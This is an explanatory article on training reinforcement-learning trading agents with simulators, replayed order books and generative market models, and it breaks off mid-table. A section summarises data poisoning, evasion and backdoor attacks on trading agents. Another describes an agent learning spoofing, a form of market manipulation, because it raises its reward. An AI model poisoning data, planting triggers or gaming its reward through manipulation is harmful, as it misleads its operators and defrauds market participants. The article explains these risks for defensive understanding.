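# Training trading agents on simulators and historical data, and the security risks this creates

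## What is a trading agent, and how does it learn?

A trading agent is a program that monitors a financial market and chooses what to buy or sell, when, and at what price. Older trading programs follow rules that people wrote. The agents described here learn their rules by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. They train almost entirely on recorded market data or in simulated markets, where bad trades lose no real money. Any faults in the data or simulator, whether accidental or deliberate, carry over into the agent's behaviour.

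### The limit order book

Much of this trading goes through a limit order book, an exchange's list of waiting buy and sell orders at each price. More than half of the world's financial markets use one, according to a 2009 estimate that appears in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (2015). A trader who posts a limit order names a price and waits. A trader who sends a market order takes the best price available at once. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, the gap between them is the spread, and the point halfway between them is the mid price. Here is a small book, with prices in dollars:

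| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | 50.03 | 900 |
| Sell | 50.02 | 500 |
| Sell (best ask) | 50.01 | 400 |
| Buy (best bid) | 49.99 | 800 |
| Buy | 49.98 | 1,000 |

The mid price is 50.00 when a market order to buy 1,000 shares arrives. It takes all 400 shares at 50.01, all 500 at 50.02, and 100 of those at 50.03, for a total of 50,017 dollars, or 17 dollars more than the same shares would have cost at the mid price. The best ask is now 50.03 and the mid price 50.01. The order alone raised the price, without any news or change in anyone's view of the company. Traders say such an order "walks the book", which *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) defines for a buyer as an order larger than the volume at the first ask level.

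A patient buyer could instead have posted a limit order at 49.99 and perhaps paid less. But most exchanges fill the earliest order first at each price (*Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book*, 2015), so the order would wait behind 800 other shares and might never be filled.

### Three jobs for an agent

*A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (Bai, Gao et al., 2024) divides the research into three tasks: optimal execution, market making and portfolio management.

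Execution means buying or selling a fixed quantity by a deadline. A fund that wants to sell a large holding usually splits it into many small orders, which together are called a metaorder. The fund must then decide how fast to sell. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, describe two extremes for a volatile share that is hard to trade. The seller can sell everything now at a known, high cost, or sell equal packets over a fixed period, which costs less on average but leaves the final revenue more uncertain. The usual measure of performance is the implementation shortfall, which is the value of the holding at the starting price minus what the seller receives.

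A market maker posts buy and sell orders at the same time and earns the spread when both fill, which is two cents a share in the book above. If only the buy orders fill and the price then drops, the market maker is left with an inventory of shares that have lost value, so researchers often subtract a penalty for inventory from the agent's score. Returns can be small. In simulated markets designed to be adverse, the agent in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) earned an annualised 1.31 per cent, against 0.76 per cent for a simpler benchmark strategy.

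Portfolio management means deciding how to divide money among assets and when to change the division. The agent is most often scored on the portfolio's return, sometimes adjusted for risk. This task is coarser than execution because the portfolio agent only decides, for example, to sell 10,000 shares, and an execution agent then has to carry out the sale.

### Selling 10,000 shares in 30 minutes

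Suppose an agent has that job and makes one decision a minute. The design below takes a buying task from *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (Espana, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025), changes it to selling, and rescales it.

The *state* is what the agent observes at each decision: the minutes left, the shares still to sell, the best bid price, and the volumes waiting at the best bid and the best ask. The volumes are included because an imbalance between them helps predict the next price move. The *action* is to sell nothing, half of the shares wanted at the best bid, or all of them. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the state into an action.

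The *reward* is the number that training tries to maximise. If the agent sells $n_k$ shares at price $P_k$ in minute $k$, and the mid price at the start was $P_0$, its reward for that minute is

$$r_k = n_k\,(P_k - P_0)$$

Selling 400 shares at 49.99 gives a reward of 400 × (−0.01), or −4. Selling 400 after the bid falls to 49.90 gives −40. The agent also receives a penalty for each share left unsold at the deadline. Without this penalty, the best policy in a falling market would be to sell nothing.

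A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. Espana and colleagues use 0.995, so a dollar lost at the last of 30 decisions counts as about 86 cents. The objective is the expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{29} \gamma^{k}\, r_k\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the ways the half hour might go when the agent follows $\pi$. Training is a search for the policy with the highest $J$.

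The search needs *exploration*, or trying actions that do not currently look best. An agent that never waits, for example, cannot learn what waiting is worth. In Espana and colleagues' method, every action is random at first, and the share of random actions then falls to 1 per cent over the first 3 per cent of training.

For each possible action, their network outputs an estimate of $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The agent acts, the simulator returns a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and the program stores the result. It then draws a batch of stored results and adjusts the network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $r + \gamma\,Q(s',a^{*})$, where $a^{*}$ is the action the network estimates to be best in the new state. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplies the value of $Q(s',a^{*})$, because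 using the same network to choose an action and estimate its value tends to make the estimate too high. Over many updates, the effect of the deadline penalty spreads back, minute by minute, to the value estimates for the decisions that led to it.

Espana and colleagues ran about 500,000 training episodes. Early on the agent got worse because it learned to trade cautiously, ran out of time and incurred the penalty. It recovered, and over 20,000 test episodes its average reward was −0.259, compared with −0.365 for buying equal slices and −0.342 for the best of their other fixed rules. Its results also varied more between episodes than those of that best rule. The agent was tested in the same simulator it trained in, so these figures show that it learned the simulator well, but not that it was ready to trade in a real market.

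### Price moves the agent causes

Some price changes would have happened if the agent had stayed at home. Others happen because it traded. Almgren and Chriss write both into one equation for a seller:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + \sigma\sqrt{\tau}\,\xi_k - \tau\,g\!\left(\frac{n_k}{\tau}\right)$$

$S_k$ is the market price after interval $k$, and $\tau$ is the length of the interval. The middle term is the market's own movement, a volatility $\sigma$ multiplied by a random draw $\xi_k$ that does not depend on the seller. The last term is the permanent impact of the selling. Its function $g$ converts the rate of selling into a fall in price that lasts at least until the whole sale is over. A separate function gives the temporary impact, which lowers the price the seller receives during the interval but does not carry over to the next one, because other traders refill the order book. Market impact is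 the general name for price changes caused by the agent's own orders.

A trade affects the market directly by using up waiting orders, and indirectly because other traders see it and respond. In the simulator of Espana and colleagues, when a buyer takes half of the shares at the best ask, the quoted price doesn't change immediately, but on average it then drifts upwards because the thinner queue affects what happens next. To capture much the same effect, Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, put their agent among programmed "tactical" traders who react to imbalances in the order book.

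Bai and colleagues give the exact condition under which an agent can learn from replayed historical data. They split the state into a market part $x_t$ (prices, volumes, news) and a private part $z_t$ (the agent's cash and shares). Replay is valid if the next $x$ depends only on the current $x$, whatever the agent does, and the next $z$ follows by simple bookkeeping. A small investor choosing a portfolio comes close to meeting this condition. The seller of 10,000 shares may not, because buyers may lower or withdraw their bids in response to the sale, and a recording of a day without that sale doesn't show their response. Bai and colleagues observe that many papers on trade execution train or test on historical data and overlook this problem. The size of the error depends on the size of the order and on the market.

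### Learning in a simulator, from a log, or live

In a simulator, the agent acts, the simulated market advances, and the cycle repeats for as long as the computing budget lasts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that researchers who own the simulator can generate millions of such runs at almost no extra cost. It also lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved.

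In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns without a simulator, from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards produced by someone else's trading. It cannot try actions that are missing from the dataset, but the network still estimates their value. If nobody in the dataset sold more than 500 shares in a minute, the network will still produce an estimate for selling 5,000, and nothing in the data can correct it. If that estimate is too high, the update rule described above will select selling 5,000 as the best next action and pass the error back to earlier states. *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) describes this as the main challenge of the offline setting. A common remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour in the data.

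An agent that learns live adjusts its policy from the results of its own real orders, and pays for its mistakes in money.

"Online" reinforcement learning means that the agent interacts with an environment while it learns. That environment can be a simulator, so the term doesn't necessarily imply live trading. Bai and colleagues class every study they surveyed as online, though the environments they discuss are mostly replayed history and simulated markets.

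### Agents built on language models

A newer kind of agent uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, to turn headlines, company filings and prices into a trading decision. Some developers add reinforcement learning. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) gives Trading-R1 as an example. The network of Espana and colleagues starts from random numbers and learns only from its simulator. A language model, by contrast, has already been trained on an enormous amount of text before it is given any trading task, including reports of what happened to particular shares on particular dates.

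Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested this by giving a model only a company's ticker symbol and the dates of an earnings announcement, with no news or prices, and asking which way the share would move relative to the market. GPT-5.6 Luna was right for 59.2 per cent of announcements before the end of its training data and 53.3 per cent of those after. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* warns that such a comparison cannot by itself separate memory from skill, but a ticker and dates provide very little basis for a skilled prediction. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites a more direct demonstration of memory, in which language models recalled past S&P 500 prices verbatim.

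This kind of fault is called look-ahead bias. *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines it as access to future information during training or evaluation, which makes performance look better than it will be in real trading. A developer can look for the leak in the data files of an ordinary trading program, but with a language model the leak may be in the model itself.

### From data to live trading, and where an attacker can get in

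Developers usually start with recorded market data. They replay it, use it as a fixed training dataset, or build a simulator from it. They train the policy, run a backtest (a test of the strategy on past data), and only then let the agent trade real money. For a trading agent, pre-training means all the learning on recorded or simulated markets before it trades real money. Language-model developers use the term differently, for the first, general stage of training on text.

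Published work often stops before the agent trades in a real market. Espana and colleagues, for example, set up a simulator using settings estimated from France Télécom trading between 2010 and 2012, and did both their training and testing in it. Bai and colleagues describe a 2019 execution study whose developers learned a simulator from data, trained an agent in it, and then ran the agent in the real market. The trial was short, at five days, but the agent made a profit and the market behaved much as the simulator had predicted.

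*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks into those at the training stage and those at the deployment stage. In a training-time attack, the attacker controls some of the training data, the model's parameters or the code. The best-known kind is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training samples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker could do this to a trading agent by altering price records. Altering a simulator's code would have much the same effect, since the simulator's output is the training data.

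A deployment-time attack, which the taxonomy calls evasion, modifies the input to a trained policy so that it gives the wrong output, without changing the policy itself. If an agent's inputs include the volumes at the best bid and ask, other traders can change those inputs by placing orders.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains a hidden behaviour into the agent and ties it to a chosen signal, called the trigger. The attacker later has to make the trigger appear in what the deployed agent observes. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. They add that control of the source code can also be enough to plant one, particularly when the model's owner has outsourced the training.

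## Why are trading agents not trained in the live market?

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) explains that safety, cost and time often keep an agent from practising enough in the environment where it will eventually work. Developers therefore train trading agents on simulators and historical prices. An agent that learned only from its own orders in a real market would need neither, so it would avoid their errors and the risk that an attacker has tampered with them.

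### Too few decisions in a day

A US stock market session lasts 6.5 hours, so an agent making one decision a second would need about 427 trading days, or 20 months, to make 10 million decisions, a plausible amount of training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Predictions and Control for Limit Order Books*, used about 6 million recorded steps from a single Hong Kong share. They got that many from 61 days of data by treating every trade in the market as if their agent had made it, which a live agent cannot do.

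One decision a second is a realistic pace for a trading agent. *Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018), from JPMorgan's electronic trading team, uses that rate as its example of a medium-frequency algorithm. The paper compares the resulting 3,600 steps an hour with about 40 in a game of chess and 200 in a game of Go.

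Slower agents would take much longer to train. The seller of 10,000 shares in the previous section could fit 13 half-hour sales into a trading session. At that rate, the 500,000 training episodes that Espana and colleagues ran would take it about 150 years. Selling many different shares at once would save time, but it would put more money at risk, and all the sales would take place in the same market conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a talk based partly on work at the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), Taylor warns that real-world training can be too slow to be useful because the environment changes in the meantime.

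### The price of exploring

Suppose each of the 10 million decisions is a 10,000-dollar trade that costs one basis point (0.01%), or one dollar. Training the agent would then cost 10 million dollars. Kinlay's *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution* gives the example of a fund manager who trades 4 billion dollars of shares a year at a cost of about 4 basis points, or 1.6 million dollars. Training the agent would cost about as much as six years of that manager's trading.

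The total depends heavily on the assumptions. An agent that trades at only one decision in ten would pay 1 million dollars. The cost per trade can be much higher in thinly traded shares. Liu and Chen (2026), in *OOM-RL*, paid about 8 basis points a trade for the less liquid shares in a Chinese index, a rate that would raise the total to 80 million dollars.

Learning would account for only part of this cost. A broker has to carry out its clients' orders anyway, so exploration costs only the difference between what the agent pays and what a competent trader would have paid. Most of the agent's actions would also not be random. If the share of random actions fell steadily on the schedule that Espana and colleagues used, only about 250,000 of the 10 million actions would be random. But the rest would come from a partly trained policy, and their own agent got worse before it got better, which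 would have cost somebody money in a live market.

### One history

Developers cannot rerun a live market to test a different decision. If an agent sells 400 shares at 10:31 and the price falls, a developer with a simulator can go back to 10:31, make the agent wait, and see whether the result is better.

Even the action the agent did take is hard to judge. Bacoyannis and colleagues note that a trade that looks bad now can turn out to be excellent by the end of the day. The agent needs many comparable cases to tell a good decision from a lucky one. In a live market it has to wait for those cases to occur, so in a year with one crash it has only one crash to learn from.

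Replaying old data does not really solve the shortage of crashes to learn from, because each replay of a crash shows the agent the same events. A simulator can generate many different crashes, although they may not be realistic.

### Disruption and the law

In the small order book shown earlier, one order for 1,000 shares moved the mid price by a cent, and an untrained agent that tries larger orders to see what happens will move it further. Bacoyannis and colleagues report that in some regions trading algorithms must behave predictably and not disrupt orderly markets, and the operator must be able to explain how the algorithm's actions produce the best possible result for the client. Such an explanation is difficult to give when the policy changes with every batch of trades. They give no example of a learning agent that disrupted a market, so this reason is precautionary.

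Training in the live market also creates a legal problem that more training would not fix. Bacoyannis and colleagues distinguish actions that are bad because of their outcomes, which an agent can learn to avoid, from actions that are bad because a rule prohibits them, which it cannot learn from its environment. For example, an agent might discover that it can post large buy orders, wait for the price to rise, sell, and then cancel the buy orders. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, but it raises the reward, so training reinforces it. The same thing can happen in a simulator, but there no other trader loses money, and the developer has a chance to notice before the agent goes live.

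Deliberately trying actions that do not look best is also hard to reconcile with a broker's duty of "best execution", which is to seek the best possible result for the client.

Developers can reduce these risks by restricting what the agent can do. Taylor suggests a filter that blocks forbidden actions. An agent that can only choose how much to sell at the best bid has little room to manipulate the market, so the number of trials and their cost are the stronger objections to training it live.

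### What JPMorgan and RBC have disclosed

JPMorgan's LOXM, a program for executing client orders, learned from billions of historic and simulated trades, according to Markets Media's *J.P. Morgan to Take AI Trading Global* (2017), which relays a Financial Times report. Vacslav Glukhov, one of the bank's researchers, told a conference that LOXM decided the size, price and duration of limit orders. In training, he said, the team simulated the orders, their execution and their market impact, then fed the rewards back to the agent (Informa Connect, *The latest in LOXM*, 2018). In their paper, Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues describe the team's order-placement agents in similar terms, without using the name LOXM, and concede that their simulated markets reproduce only some properties of real ones.

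It is unclear whether LOXM kept learning once it was trading. According to Markets Media, JPMorgan limited the program's trading behaviour "while it learned". This could mean that LOXM was still learning during its European trial, or describe a restriction on its training. Glukhov's talk did not settle the question.

RBC launched its own execution system, Aiden, in 2020. The fullest description is *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, by the bank's AI lab, RBC Borealis. Aiden observes several hundred features of the market and of its own recent behaviour, and chooses how aggressively to trade. Its reward compares the prices it gets with the volume-weighted average price of all trades in the period. The lab says it did not train Aiden live because that would take many years, and because nobody could put the algorithm into the market before it had learned to perform well. Instead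 the developers built a simulated market from historical data, in which several agents could compete and learn from one another. Taylor, who spent two and a half years at the lab, calls the approach "Simulator first" and says it "worked surprisingly well".

RBC's marketing suggests that its agents may also learn from live trading. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes the system as learning from its experiences in the market and adjusting in real time, and a release about a second algorithm, carried in Finextra's *RBC Capital Markets unveils algo for AI-based e-trading platform*, refers to gaining "experience in real-time". These phrases would fit a policy that updates itself after live trades, but they would fit a fixed policy equally well, because Aiden's behaviour changes as its inputs change from moment to moment. RBC's technical account covers only training in simulation and does not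 mention updating the policy once it is in use.

Research papers contain less evidence from live trading than they seem to. The best-known early study of reinforcement learning for execution, by Nevmyvaka and colleagues in 2006, used a year and a half of detailed NASDAQ data, but Rawat does not count it as a confirmed field deployment. The five-day real-market trial that Bai and colleagues describe, mentioned in the previous section, was probably not live. It is the study by Wei and colleagues, who write that they evaluated the trained policy on historical data. They picked the five days at random, which is only possible with recorded data, and assumed that every trade took place at the mid price.

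### OOM-RL: losing real money on purpose

Liu and Chen did use live losses as a training signal, in a system called OOM-RL ("out-of-money reinforcement learning"). Large language models write the code of a program that buys shares in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. When the program loses money, a human expert works out what went wrong and writes instructions, and the models revise the code. The models' parameters never change, and Liu and Chen acknowledge that this is reinforcement learning only in a conceptual sense.

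The trial ran from July 2024 to February 2026, for 402 trading days. The researchers used their own money, held shares without borrowing, kept a veto over every transaction, and set a rule that an episode would end if it lost 20 per cent of the starting capital. They do not state how much capital they used and have withheld the brokerage records, so outsiders cannot tell whether the orders were large enough to move prices.

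| Phase | Trading days | Main rebalancing schedule | Annualised return | CSI 300, annualised | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | Daily | 11.01% | 48.16% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 235 | Weekly | 13.55% | 19.22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 94 | Weekly | 34.48% | 5.04% | 2.06 |

(The Sharpe ratio is return relative to volatility, so higher is better.)

The strategy used in the first phase had made large profits in simulation while trading about 67 times the portfolio's value a year. In live trading, each trade cost about 8 basis points. At that turnover, this comes to roughly 5 per cent of the capital a year, or 11 per cent if the turnover figure counts only one side of each exchange. Liu and Chen blame this cost for wiping out the simulated advantage, but it cannot easily explain all of the 37-point gap with the index, so the strategy was probably also picking the wrong shares. After these losses,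 Liu and Chen discussed the problem with the language model and switched to weekly trading by hand. The structured feedback process did not exist yet.

The last phase is short, so its impressive returns could be luck. After adjusting for the portfolio's exposure to the market, Liu and Chen estimate an extra return of about 30 per cent a year, with a p-value of 0.094, which misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the same daily average and variability had continued, the result would have crossed that threshold after about 126 days. Even an apparent edge as large as 30 per cent a year therefore takes half a year of live trading to distinguish from luck. An agent trying to learn whether a small change in its policy helps would need far longer.

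Over the whole trial, the account gained 30.09 per cent, while a passive mix of cash, an index fund, bonds and gold gained 39.82 per cent. Liu and Chen offer the comparison only as informal context. They had no parallel control and kept changing the system, so the trial cannot show which change helped. It does show that live trading can reveal a cost that a simulation left out, but it is far from showing that an agent can learn to trade from live losses alone, because people interpreted the losses and made the most important change themselves.

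### Simulator first, then live

Once someone has measured a trading cost of 8 basis points, a developer can add it to the simulator. This makes hybrid training attractive. The agent learns mostly offline and uses a small amount of live experience to correct what it learned. If live adjustment took 1 per cent of the 10 million decisions, it would last just over four sessions and cost 100,000 dollars at the earlier rate.

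*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) proposes moving cautiously from historical simulation to paper trading, and then to live pilots with limited capital. In paper trading, the agent sees live prices but sends no real orders. This can reveal slow data or interrupted quotes, but it cannot show how the market responds to the agent. Observing that response requires real orders, and a pilot with very small orders will reveal little about the impact of large ones.

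Developers can use live results to correct the simulator and then retrain the policy in it. Wei and colleagues note that most work with learned simulators relies on some feedback from reality, because errors in the simulator can otherwise lead the policy in the wrong direction. Developers can also train several policies in advance and use live results to set the weight of each. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025) studies this second approach in simulation, with market makers trained against zero, one, five or seven competitors. Choosing among four finished policies should take far fewer trades than adjusting every parameter of a neural network.

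Adjusting the network itself is the most flexible option and the hardest to supervise, because the policy that is trading no longer exactly matches the one the firm tested. It also lets other traders influence the training data, because their orders affect the results the agent learns from.

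## What do trading agents train on instead?

Developers train trading agents on five kinds of source: tables of past prices, replayed order records, equations, simulated exchanges with programmed traders, and neural networks that generate new market data. Suppose an agent sells 800 shares into the small order book shown earlier. The sale uses up every bid at 49.99, so the best bid drops to 49.98 and the mid price falls from 50.00 to 49.995. The sources differ mainly in how they produce the next state of the market after an action like this.

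### Price bars

A price bar records the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices and the volume traded over a fixed period, such as a day or a minute. *FinRL-Meta* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2022) turns tables of such bars into hundreds of training environments, using more than 30 data sources for shares, currencies and cryptocurrencies. The environments follow the conventions of OpenAI Gym, a standard interface that lets the same learning program run in many environments. A reset function returns to the starting date. A step function applies the agent's action and moves to the next row of the table. A reward function then computes, for example, the change in the portfolio's value.

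If the current price is 50.00, selling 800 shares adds 40,000 dollars to the agent's cash, minus a trading cost. Liu and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example, which would be 40 dollars. The environment then loads the next row, which holds the next historical price. That price and the percentage cost would be the same whether the agent sold eight shares or eight million. The example rate is slightly higher than the 8 basis points (0.08 per cent) that Liu and Chen paid, but a flat rate does not account for how costs rise with the size of an order.

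The table can also include company earnings, news sentiment and other data, and each addition can introduce look-ahead bias. To prevent this, FinRL-Meta holds back earnings for the quarter ending in June until 1 September, because companies publish them weeks after the quarter ends. Liu and colleagues also warn of survivorship bias, in which a dataset that leaves out companies no longer listed on the exchange makes shares look like better investments than they were.

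The AI4Finance Foundation, which runs the project, now directs people who want to trade live to a newer system, FinRL-X.

### Market replay

Price bars leave out the order book. A market replay rebuilds it from an exchange's messages, which record each new order, cancellation and trade. The simulator starts from a real book and applies the messages one at a time. The agent's orders enter the same book under the same matching rules. Researchers often use LOBSTER, a dataset of reconstructed NASDAQ order books. *JAX-LOB* (Frey, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator that processes thousands of books in parallel on a graphics chip, which greatly speeds up training.

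In a replay, the agent's 800 shares sell at a realistic 49.99. The next recorded message might cancel a buy order that the agent has just filled, and the developer then has to decide how to handle a message that no longer makes sense. The recording also lacks other traders' responses to the sale, the problem described earlier. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers often neglect these responses on the grounds that the agent's orders are small and well spaced.

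A developer can write a rule for how a replay reacts to the agent's orders, but the replay then reacts only as that rule specifies. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one replay in which using up all the orders at the best price shifts all later messages. In another, each of the agent's orders pushes the price by one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows, and a third of that push then fades.

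### Equations

A developer can also discard the recording and draw each market move from a probability model. The Almgren and Chriss equation given earlier is a simple simulator that repeatedly draws a random number, adds the resulting price change, and subtracts the impact of the sale. *Model-based gym environments for limit order book trading* (Jerome and Savani, 2022) packages models of this kind for training agents in market making and execution.

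More detailed models generate individual orders. A review, *Limit Order Book Simulations* (2024), groups many of them as point processes, in which each type of event, such as a new buy order or a cancelled sell order, has its own rate. The simulator draws a random waiting time for each type, carries out whichever event comes first, updates the book and draws again. In the simplest versions, called zero-intelligence models, one type of event has no effect on the rate of another. In a Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rates of later ones:

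$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \sum_{t_k^{(j)} < t} \alpha_{ij}\, e^{-\beta_{ij}\left(t - t_k^{(j)}\right)}$$

Here $\lambda_i(t)$ is the rate of event type $i$ at time $t$, and $\mu_i$ is its normal rate. Each earlier event of type $j$, at time $t_k^{(j)}$, adds $\alpha_{ij}$ to the rate, and this addition fades at speed $\beta_{ij}$. If sell orders normally arrive at 2 a second, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one sell order immediately raises the rate to 3, which falls to about 2.4 after two seconds.

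In a zero-intelligence model, the agent's sale removes 800 shares from the bid, but new orders keep arriving at the usual rates. In a Hawkes model, the sale makes further selling more likely for a few seconds, if the developer counts it as an event. In the queue-reactive model that Espana and colleagues used, order arrival rates depend on queue lengths, so using up the best bid changes those rates.

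These models need little data. The order-level versions that Nigmatulin and colleagues tested have between 90 and about 1,500 parameters, which developers can estimate from a month of records for one stock.

### Programmed traders

An agent-based simulator produces prices from the orders of many separate trading programs. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a simulated exchange, modelled on NASDAQ, that can support tens of thousands of these programs. A central program keeps a queue of timed messages. It takes the earliest message, moves the simulated clock to that message's time and delivers it. If the recipient is still busy, the message goes back into the queue. Otherwise the recipient acts, usually by sending its own messages, which arrive after a delay for computing and network travel. The exchange also receives messages this way and matches the traders' orders.

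In the basic set-up, when a background trader activates, it cancels its unfilled orders and requests the last price from the exchange. It then receives a noisy copy of the real historical price at that moment, uses this to update its estimate of what the share is worth, and places an order in the direction of the estimate. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (Byrd, 2019) describes an alternative to real prices, in which the share's underlying value follows a random process that tends to return to an average, with occasional large shocks.

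After the agent's sale, the last price is 49.99. Traders whose estimate is 50.00 place buy orders, so the price tends to recover. But their estimates come only from history and noise, so none of them will infer from a large sale that the seller knows something they don't. Developers can add traders who respond to other traders' orders, such as momentum traders, who sell after prices fall.

ABIDES gives each trader its own stream of random numbers so that reruns can be compared. If a researcher repeats a simulated day with one extra order, every later difference results from that order.

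The original program ran from start to finish without stopping, which made it awkward for reinforcement learning. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) added a placeholder trader. When this trader is due to act, the simulation pauses and returns the state of the market to the learning program, which chooses an action. The simulation then resumes with that action as its next event. In one of the paper's two training tasks, the agent must buy or sell 20,000 shares in four hours. It makes a decision every ten seconds and each order is for 50 shares, so it has 1,440 decisions and must trade at 400 or more of them to finish.

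Byrd and Balch at Georgia Tech developed ABIDES with Hybinette at the University of Georgia. According to Georgia Tech's *Holy Hand Grenade of Antioch*, a student trading assignment, J.P. Morgan uses ABIDES to develop and evaluate trading algorithms. JPMorgan Chase hosts a version in a public code repository.

### Generating the next order

A generative simulator learns its behaviour from recorded orders, much as a language model learns from text. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) at JPMorgan trained a network of 524 million parameters on proprietary data covering billions of events in more than 9,000 US shares.

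They first convert each event into a single number, or token. An event has five features: the time since the previous event, the order's price relative to the mid price, its volume, whether it adds or cancels an order, and whether it is on the buy or sell side. They sort each of the first three into 16 bins, and each of the other two has two possible values, which gives 16 × 16 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 16,384 possible tokens. In their example, an offer to sell 750 Apple shares at two cents above the mid price, eight seconds after the previous event, becomes token 6,011.

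For each position in a sequence, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(e_t \mid e_1, \ldots, e_{t-1})$$

where $e_t$ is the event that really came next. The loss falls as the network gives higher probabilities to the real events. The training was modest by the standards of language models, at about three weeks on three A100 chips.

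To run the trained network as a market, the researchers connect it to a program that keeps an order book and matches orders. They give the network a stretch of real events, then repeat four steps:

1. The network outputs its probabilities, and the program draws the next event from them.
2. The matching program carries out the event.
3. It updates the book and the mid price.
4. The event and the new market state become inputs to the next prediction.

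If an agent sold 800 shares in this market, the sale would change the order book and become part of the history the network predicts from. The sale could then affect later orders, even though no one wrote a rule for how traders respond. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues propose training execution agents this way but have not reported doing it.

Neural generators are slow, which is a practical obstacle to training agents on them. In tests by Nigmatulin and colleagues, equation-based models took about 4 seconds to generate a run of about 40,000 messages on an ordinary processor, while neural generators took between 39 seconds and 12 minutes on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Run one after another, 500,000 training episodes of that length would take 23 days with the equation-based models and at least 226 days with the neural generators. Developers would run many episodes at once, but the neural generators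 would still cost far more to use.

### Generating snapshots

FlowLOB, released in August 2026, generates snapshots of the order book instead of individual orders. Wang, Bacalum and colleagues (2026) trained it on eight Hong Kong shares. Given a recent window of the book, it generates the next 32 snapshots at once, each with ten price levels on each side. The user also sets the trend, volatility, liquidity and imbalance of the simulated market.

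The method is called flow matching. Take a real window of snapshots $x_0$ and a window of random noise $z$, and blend them in proportion $t$, so that $x_t = (1-t)z + t\,x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ sees the blend and the conditions $c$, meaning the recent window and the user's settings, and learns the direction from noise to data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert v_\theta(x_t, c, t) - (x_0 - z)\rVert^2\right]$$

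To generate a new window, the program starts from fresh noise and moves in the predicted direction. Ten steps are enough, so FlowLOB takes less compute to run than diffusion models, a related technique that needs many more steps.

FlowLOB doesn't produce individual orders, so it has no built-in way to process the agent's sale. A developer could write the sale into the recent window before generating the next window, but Wang and colleagues tested changes to the four settings, not to the agent's trades.

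### How researchers score realism

A good simulator should reproduce the statistical regularities of real markets. For example, very large price moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, and shares trade most heavily near the open and the close. In *Get Real*, Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019) collected dozens of these regularities and checked some of them in the ABIDES simulator. A mixed population of 100 traders produced more realistic price changes than 100 zero-intelligence traders did. But the mixed market was quietest at the open and the close, the reverse of the real pattern, and too many of its orders arrived almost simultaneously.

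Their comparison relied largely on plots, whereas LOB-Bench uses numerical measures. It computes a statistic, such as the spread, the volume of waiting orders or the time between messages, in both real and generated data, and measures the distance between the two distributions. Suppose the real spread is one cent 60 per cent of the time, two cents 30 per cent and three cents 10 per cent, and the simulated figures are 50, 30 and 20. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, or 0.1, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) distance is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, also 0.1 here. The Wasserstein distance weights the misplaced share by how far it has to move, here a tenth of the distribution by two cents, or 0.2 cents. If the simulator had put that extra tenth at ten cents, the Wasserstein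 distance would rise to 0.9 cents, while the other two would stay at 0.1.

Nagy and colleagues compared five models, and LOBS5, a neural network that generates individual orders, scored best overall. Every model drifted further from real data the longer it ran, because each generated order feeds into the next prediction and small errors accumulate. A classifier they trained to tell real order books from generated ones scored 0.83 on LOBS5's data for Alphabet shares, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the generated data was still fairly easy to spot.

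Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues report these K–S distances for TradeFM and two simpler models (lower is better):

| Quantity | Zero intelligence | Hawkes | TradeFM |
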